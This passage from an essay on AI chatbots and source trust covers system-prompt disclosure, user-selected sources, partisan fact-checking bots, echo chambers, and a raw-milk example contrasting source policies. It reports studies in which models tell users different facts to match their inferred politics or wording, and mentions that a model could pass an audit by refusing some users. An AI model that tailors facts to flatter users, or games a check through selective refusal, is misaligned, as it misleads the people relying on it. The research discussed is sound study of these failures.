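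Agreement about general rules may also hide disagreement about sources. Most Democrats and Republicans would probably agree that a chatbot should use reliable sources, but many would disagree about whether CNN is one. A useful public consultation would have to ask about particular conflicts, such as one between a police department and a local newspaper, and report each group's answers separately.

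The government can fairly set conditions for the models it buys and punish specific false claims in advertising. It has a weak claim to rank the sources everyone else's chatbot uses, because it is one of those sources. That leaves companies to write the general rules, and the public needs enough information to criticise those rules.

### What disclosure would add

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that the law could require companies to publish their system prompts. They cite a 2026 study by Anna Neumann and colleagues in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Such a law would have a better chance in court than the FTC's proposal. Under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the government can make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", and a system prompt is an existing text.

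A system prompt law would require xAI to publish the sentence telling Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased, while the FTC's proposal might require a company in that position to announce that it puts an ideological aim ahead of accuracy. xAI would presumably reply that it wrote the sentence to make Grok more accurate. Few companies would admit to suppressing accuracy, so such notices would rarely appear unless the FTC forced companies to publish them.

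Outsiders would not have known about Grok's instruction without published prompts, but prompts show only part of what determines a model's trust in sources. Khan and colleagues found that telling models not to favour any source had little effect, so a model with a neutral prompt could still have strong preferences. Prompts also don't show which publishers have blocked the model's developer or signed a deal with it.

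Test results would tell users more. A company could attribute the same claim to many different sources and publish how often its model accepted it from each. It could also publish which sites its search system finds most often and which ones the model cites. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think current AI benchmarks have too many flaws for the law to require them, but companies could publish such results voluntarily. Outside researchers can already run the first test.

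Publishing too much detail about source rules could help people manipulate the results. If a company published the exact features that make its model trust a local news site, the operator of the Kalamazoo Beacon could copy them. Google deals with this by publishing the manual its quality raters use while keeping most of its ranking formula secret.

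## One standard for everyone or each user's own

Users could also decide how much a model trusts each source, instead of leaving that to companies or governments. Khan and colleagues suggest that controls for adjusting or overriding a model's source preferences could become essential. Some products already offer some of these controls.

### What users can already choose

Google's Preferred Sources feature lets people pick the outlets they want to see more often in Top Stories, the box of news results in Google Search. When Google opened it to English-language users worldwide in December 2025, people had chosen nearly 90,000 different sites (Google, *Preferred Sources in Top Stories is now available in English*, 2025). By the time Google extended it to all supported languages in April 2026, they had chosen over 200,000 (Google, *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages*, 2026).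 The latest figure is more than 600,000 (Google, *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*). These counts don't show how many people use the feature. Half of those who tried the test version picked four or more sources, according to BGR's *How To Enable Preferred News Sources In Google Search*.

Google also reports that people click through to a site twice as often after choosing it. Some of that increase probably comes from their seeing the site more often, and some from their choosing sites they already wanted to read. The click rate doesn't measure whether they end up better informed.

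The setting has had less influence on AI answers. In May 2026, 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode and AI Overviews will highlight your Preferred Sources* reported that a chosen site got a "Preferred" badge if it happened to appear in an answer. The badge affects only what the user notices. Google was also working on using the choice as a ranking signal, which would affect what the model reads.

Chatbot users can also list trusted outlets in custom instructions, which the model receives with every conversation, or in a memory of details saved from earlier chats. But these functions also give the model clues about the user's politics. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers used both functions to give ChatGPT opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on unrelated subjects. The answers shifted with the politics ChatGPT had inferred. Without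 that information, its answers were most like those for left-leaning users. Even that baseline may not be neutral, since *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model may adapt to whoever it infers is running the test.

### Whether models change facts to suit the user

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on factual answers. In each of 7,500 scripted conversations, an invented user chatted with one of six AI systems, usually revealing a view, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored the answers on climate change from 0 to 10, where 10 matched the scientific consensus. One model scored a further set of answers on vaccine safety.

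| System | Climate score, strong sceptics | Climate score, users who strongly accept the evidence | Estimated gap on vaccine safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.82 | 9.94 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.97 | 10.00 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 9.47 | 10.00 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.78 | 8.35 | 2.8 |

The last column multiplies Timoneda's estimate for a one-step change in the user's views by four, the number of steps between the extremes. Four of the six systems gave everyone nearly the same answer on climate change. Grok did not. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Its answers to users who accepted the evidence also scored below the 9.64 it averaged when given no information about the user, so agreeing with the user can't fully explain the pattern.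 Gemma rarely contradicted the consensus, but it took a position in only 52% to 58% of its answers to sceptics, the users most likely to be wrong, compared with at least 96% for everyone else.

A model can also pick up cues that the user never meant to give. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real people's chatbot conversations before unrelated yes-or-no questions. On politically charged facts, Llama 3 and Qwen3 were more likely to give conservative-leaning answers after an older person's conversation and liberal-leaning answers after a younger person's. Both are open models, and newer models now outperform them.

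Models may give different people different facts without saying anything false. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, on behalf of 100 invented Americans. The models' scores for how similar their answers were in meaning ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, out of a maximum of 1. Grok-4 was the most consistent, although the later Grok 4.3 changed its climate answers more than any other system in Timoneda's experiment. The tests also differed in design, because Banyas and colleagues described users' backgrounds while Timoneda's users stated their opinions.

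Leaving out one side's case is a particular risk once the user has expressed an opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on news about policy disputes. The share of responses that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28% when the user stated an opinion, and to 20% when the model received only a description of the user's political type. Because the disputes were about policy, the results are weaker evidence of how models handle plain facts.

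Fu and colleagues also found that models can follow a user's label over what the user says. When someone described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, two of the models moved to the right by almost 7 points on a scale from −10 to 10. A user's vocabulary can work as a label too. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", reversed which side open-weight models took in 16.9% of paired questions, compared with 4.2% for closed models. Developers who want a model to follow a user's trust in sources should ask the user, because a guess from party or wording may be badly wrong.

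### Why sycophancy is hard to remove

Following the user and following a source seem to be closely related in current models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that four models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families had answered correctly and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it was the user's own belief. When the user and a credible-looking source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly chose the source's. The results changed little when only a private grader, rather than the user, would see the answer, which suggests that the models were not mainly trying to please the user.

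In another test, the added claim was right half the time. Claude Opus 5 was much less likely than Claude Sonnet 5 to adopt the claim, whether it came from the user (21% vs. 78%) or from a source described as trustworthy (27% vs. 98%). Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy lowered the adoption of both users' claims and trustworthy sources' claims. A developer who trains a model to resist its users may therefore get one that also ignores good corrections.

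If a user tells a model in its source settings that a newsletter is trustworthy, the model may start to treat the newsletter's unsupported claims like an expert's. A model's memory of a user carries a similar risk. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that personalised models sometimes answered factual questions to fit a user's history instead of the truth.

### When people choose a partisan fact-checker

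*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested something close to a separate standard of trust for each user, with 705 Americans. The study used two fact-checking chatbots built on the same model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other only right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each also had instructions to reflect its side's outlook and to cite a fact-checking site if possible. Coloured badges showed the political leaning of every source.

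Some participants used both chatbots, and others chose one after seeing examples of its outlets. Among those who chose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. A developer who assigned sources by ideology would have given more than a third of these conservatives a chatbot they didn't pick.

| | Left-leaning chatbot | Right-leaning chatbot |
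|---|---|---|
| True headlines it labelled correctly | 88% to 91% | 80% to 86% |
| False headlines it labelled correctly | 90% to 91% | 85% to 91% |

The gap is modest, but it might have been larger without the fact-checkers that both chatbots could draw on. The instructions about outlook may also have contributed to the gap. The answer key came from fact-checkers, Reuters and the Associated Press, whose judgement some conservatives would dispute.

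People believed the chatbots even when the chatbots' politics differed from their own. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by about a point on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by about 0.8. Opposing politics made a chatbot somewhat less convincing only about true headlines that were politically unwelcome to the reader. So a model doesn't have to share a user's sources to persuade them. Wrong verdicts were also persuasive, lowering trust in true headlines by about a point, so a user will probably not notice if their chosen sources make a model less accurate.

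Labels can matter more in other settings. He and colleagues cite earlier work by Horne, which found that among people with little trust in news organisations, warnings attributed to AI reduced trust more than warnings from other sources did. These people may find a chatbot more convincing than the newspapers it relies on.

### The case for one standard

If 30 of a newsletter's last 50 checkable claims were right, that track record is the same for its subscribers and its critics. A subscriber may know something the model doesn't, for instance that the newsletter was right about a local water problem before the council admitted it. That evidence about the newsletter should count for everyone who asks, but liking its politics is not evidence of the same kind.

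Relying on the sources each user trusts can also lead a model to give two people opposite answers to the same factual question. The two readers in the odds example could reasonably disagree with each other, but here a single model would be giving both answers. A doctor who told one parent that a vaccine was safe and another that it was dangerous, depending on what each had read, would be dishonest with at least one of them.

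Mistakes can also harm people who didn't choose the sources. A parent's choice of sources on vaccines affects other families, because babies usually get their first measles vaccine at about a year old and until then depend partly on other people being vaccinated.

The main weakness of a single standard is that its mistakes reach everyone at once. If every chatbot had deferred to the WHO in spring 2020, they might all have repeated its mistaken claim that COVID-19 was not airborne. When users rely on different sources, they make different mistakes, and some of them will be reading an authority's critics when those critics are right.

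### The case for the user's own trust

In *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* (2017), the best-known defence of trusting one's own side, the philosopher Regina Rini argues that giving extra credence to people who share your politics is not always a fault. Reporting involves judgements about what matters, such as which harms deserve a story and whose complaint to take seriously. If you think your values are right, you have some reason to expect better judgement from people who share them.

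This applies well to which candidate's housing plan is fairer, but much less to whether a bottle of milk contains *E. coli*, because shared values don't make anyone better at microbiology. Other philosophers object that readers typically give shared politics too much weight even where it is relevant. Dan Kahan and colleagues found that people were more willing to call a well-qualified scientist an expert when that scientist's conclusion suited their values.

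Rini's argument also does not lead directly to trusting different sources for different users. Rini defends readers, who have limited time and have to rely on someone. A model can read both sides and check their records, so it has less need of that shortcut. Rini's own remedy for fake news is to change institutions such as social media platforms.

Two other arguments for relying on each user's own trust don't depend on shared values. Institutions make mistakes and sometimes come under political control, as the CDC did. Also, nobody elected OpenAI or Google to decide which newspapers millions of people should believe, and a user who can see and change the settings has at least some protection against a company's bias. These are good reasons to give users control over their sources, but they don't show that the model should state whatever those sources claim.

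### Echo chambers and bad beliefs

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways of being cut off from other views. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear the other side, and hearing it may be enough to change their minds. In an echo chamber, people have learned to distrust outsiders, so contrary evidence can strengthen their trust in the group, particularly if its leaders predicted that outsiders would disagree.

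A calculation shows how this can happen to someone who reasons well. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 50% chance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food safety, serves the big dairy companies. If it does, it will warn against raw milk whether or not the milk is dangerous, but if it is honest, it will warn only if the milk is dangerous. A newsletter has already persuaded the parent that there is a 10% chance raw milk is dangerous. The FDA then issues a warning.

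chance of a warning = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

chance that the FDA serves the dairy companies, after the warning = 0.5/0.55 = 91%

chance that raw milk is dangerous, after the warning = 0.1/0.55 = 18%

The warning hardly changes the parent's view of milk, but it leaves the parent with almost no trust in the FDA. If the FDA later warned about another food that the parent also thinks has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the parent would raise that estimate only to 11%. A model that used the parent's own figures would get the same results and present them as its answer.

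In *Bad Beliefs*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that people who reject expert opinion are often responding rationally to misleading evidence about whom to trust. He blames a "polluted" epistemic environment, in which unreliable sources look like reliable ones. If Levy is right, it is unfair to treat the parent as stupid. But if the chatbot relied on whichever sources each user trusts, anyone who polluted that environment, for example by turning people against the FDA, would also change the chatbot's answers.

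Nguyen's account also suggests that a single standard can backfire, because an answer that begins "the FDA says" may only confirm this parent's suspicions. Nguyen thinks people usually leave an echo chamber when they come to trust someone outside it. Derek Black, for example, grew up in a leading white nationalist family and left the movement after a Jewish fellow student kept inviting Black to dinner. A chatbot is unlikely to replace a friend, but participants in the experiment by He and colleagues often listened to a chatbot from the other side. Many people who distrust the opposing media are therefore not fully closed to it.

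### A rule that reasonable people could accept

John Rawls argued that citizens should justify the use of political power, at least on fundamental matters, with reasons that all reasonable people could accept. He considered people reasonable if they want fair terms of cooperation and recognise that others can honestly disagree. A chatbot company lacks a state's power to coerce people, so this requirement of public reason doesn't strictly apply to it. It is still a useful test, because a popular model's rule about which sources to trust affects millions of people who had no part in writing it.

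The rule "Trust the New York Times over Fox News" fails the test because it gives a Fox viewer no reason to accept the ranking. A much better rule is to favour sources that publish their evidence, correct their errors and have usually been right about claims that were later settled. People can accept this rule before they know which outlets it will rank highest. A rule of telling each user what that user's sources say treats users equally, but the parent of a baby exposed to measles could reasonably reject it.

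The test is harder to apply when people disagree about the science itself. Rawls allowed appeals to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". If this means controversial among the public, a model couldn't rely on the research on vaccines and autism. If it means controversial among researchers, anyone applying the rule has already decided to trust researchers. A defender of the single standard can answer that not every objection is reasonable. Someone who rejects track records and published evidence should offer others another way to find out who is right.

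### A parent asks about raw milk

Suppose a parent who subscribes to a wellness newsletter and distrusts the FDA asks a language model whether raw milk is safe for a three-year-old. Raw milk has not been pasteurised (heated to kill harmful bacteria). According to the newsletter, raw milk from a clean farm is safe and protects children against asthma.

| | Fixed standard | Full deference | Middle policy |
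|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | Health agencies, journals and doctors' groups | The newsletter and sources it recommends | All of these |
| What it shows first | Official advice | The newsletter's case | The newsletter's case, labelled as the parent's choice |
| What it states as true | Raw milk is not safe for a young child | Raw milk from a clean farm is safe | Raw milk is not safe for a young child |

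A model following the fixed standard would get the main point right by warning that raw milk can carry *E. coli*, *Salmonella*, *Listeria* and *Campylobacter*. Some strains of *E. coli* can cause kidney failure in young children. Healthy-looking cows can carry these bacteria, so a clean farm lowers the risk without removing it. But a model that only repeated official warnings might never mention that several European studies found less asthma among children who drank unprocessed farm milk. A parent who has read about those studies could conclude that the model is hiding something.

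Under full deference, the model trusts each source as much as the parent does, so it would tell the parent that the milk is safe. This isn't quite sycophancy, since the model would also pass on unwelcome advice from the newsletter. But here the three-year-old, who didn't choose the sources, bears the risk.

Under the middle policy, the user chooses what the model reads and shows, but not what it asserts. The model would explain the newsletter's argument fairly and confirm that the asthma studies exist. It would add that the studies compared families who differed in other ways, so they can't prove that the milk was responsible, and their findings don't remove the danger of infection. It would say plainly that raw milk is not safe for a three-year-old and that pasteurised milk is the safer choice.

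The model could make this case without citing the FDA. In August 2025 Florida's health department linked 21 illnesses, six of them in children under ten, to raw milk from one farm. Joseph Ladapo, who led the department, was a prominent critic of federal vaccine advice, so he had no obvious reason to defend the federal authorities. The tests for judging rival experts, which helped with the CDC's changed page, would also favour such evidence. A parent who trusts the FDA would get the same answer, although the sources cited might differ.

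If an adult asked about drinking raw milk themselves, the model should describe the same bacteria and studies. Whether the taste is worth the risk is a question of values, so the model can leave that decision to the user.

### Where the middle policy could fail

Letting users choose what they see can mislead them even if the model asserts nothing false. The Kalamazoo Beacon misled readers in this way by covering only one candidate. The policy therefore works better if users can add sources but can't remove the evidence that decides a factual question. A parent could put the newsletter first and hide the FDA's page, but the model would still have to use another source to report the outbreaks. Some users will consider this limit a broken promise, so the company should tell users about it when they choose their settings.

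The order of sources in an answer also matters. Levy argues that people reasonably treat the way someone presents options as a kind of recommendation, so a newsletter at the top of an answer will look like the model's recommendation. A badge like Google's can reduce this problem if it makes clear that the user chose the source.

The hardest part is technical, because the policy depends on a model reading a favoured source without letting the user's trust affect its verdict, and Shapira and colleagues give reason to doubt that it can. A developer could have the model work out the factual answer without seeing the user's settings, then use the settings only to choose examples and order. Brian Christian and Matan Mazor have proposed a related method, called self-blinding, to reduce bias and sycophancy. *When Personalization Misleads* tested another method, which adjusts the model as it answers,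 and found that factual accuracy improved substantially without losing personalisation.

Someone also has to decide which claims the model may assert, and that will usually be the company. The middle policy reduces this power but doesn't remove it, since users can see the sources they trust and read the case against the model's answer. A company could limit its own discretion by having the model assert only what several independent kinds of evidence support, and give a probability or describe the dispute for everything else.

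Outsiders could use an experiment like Timoneda's to check whether a product follows the policy. They would give the same factual question to users with different lists of trusted sources, and score the model's assertions separately from the sources it shows. Only the sources should vary between users. They would also have to count refusals, because a model could otherwise pass by declining to answer anyone who distrusts the FDA.
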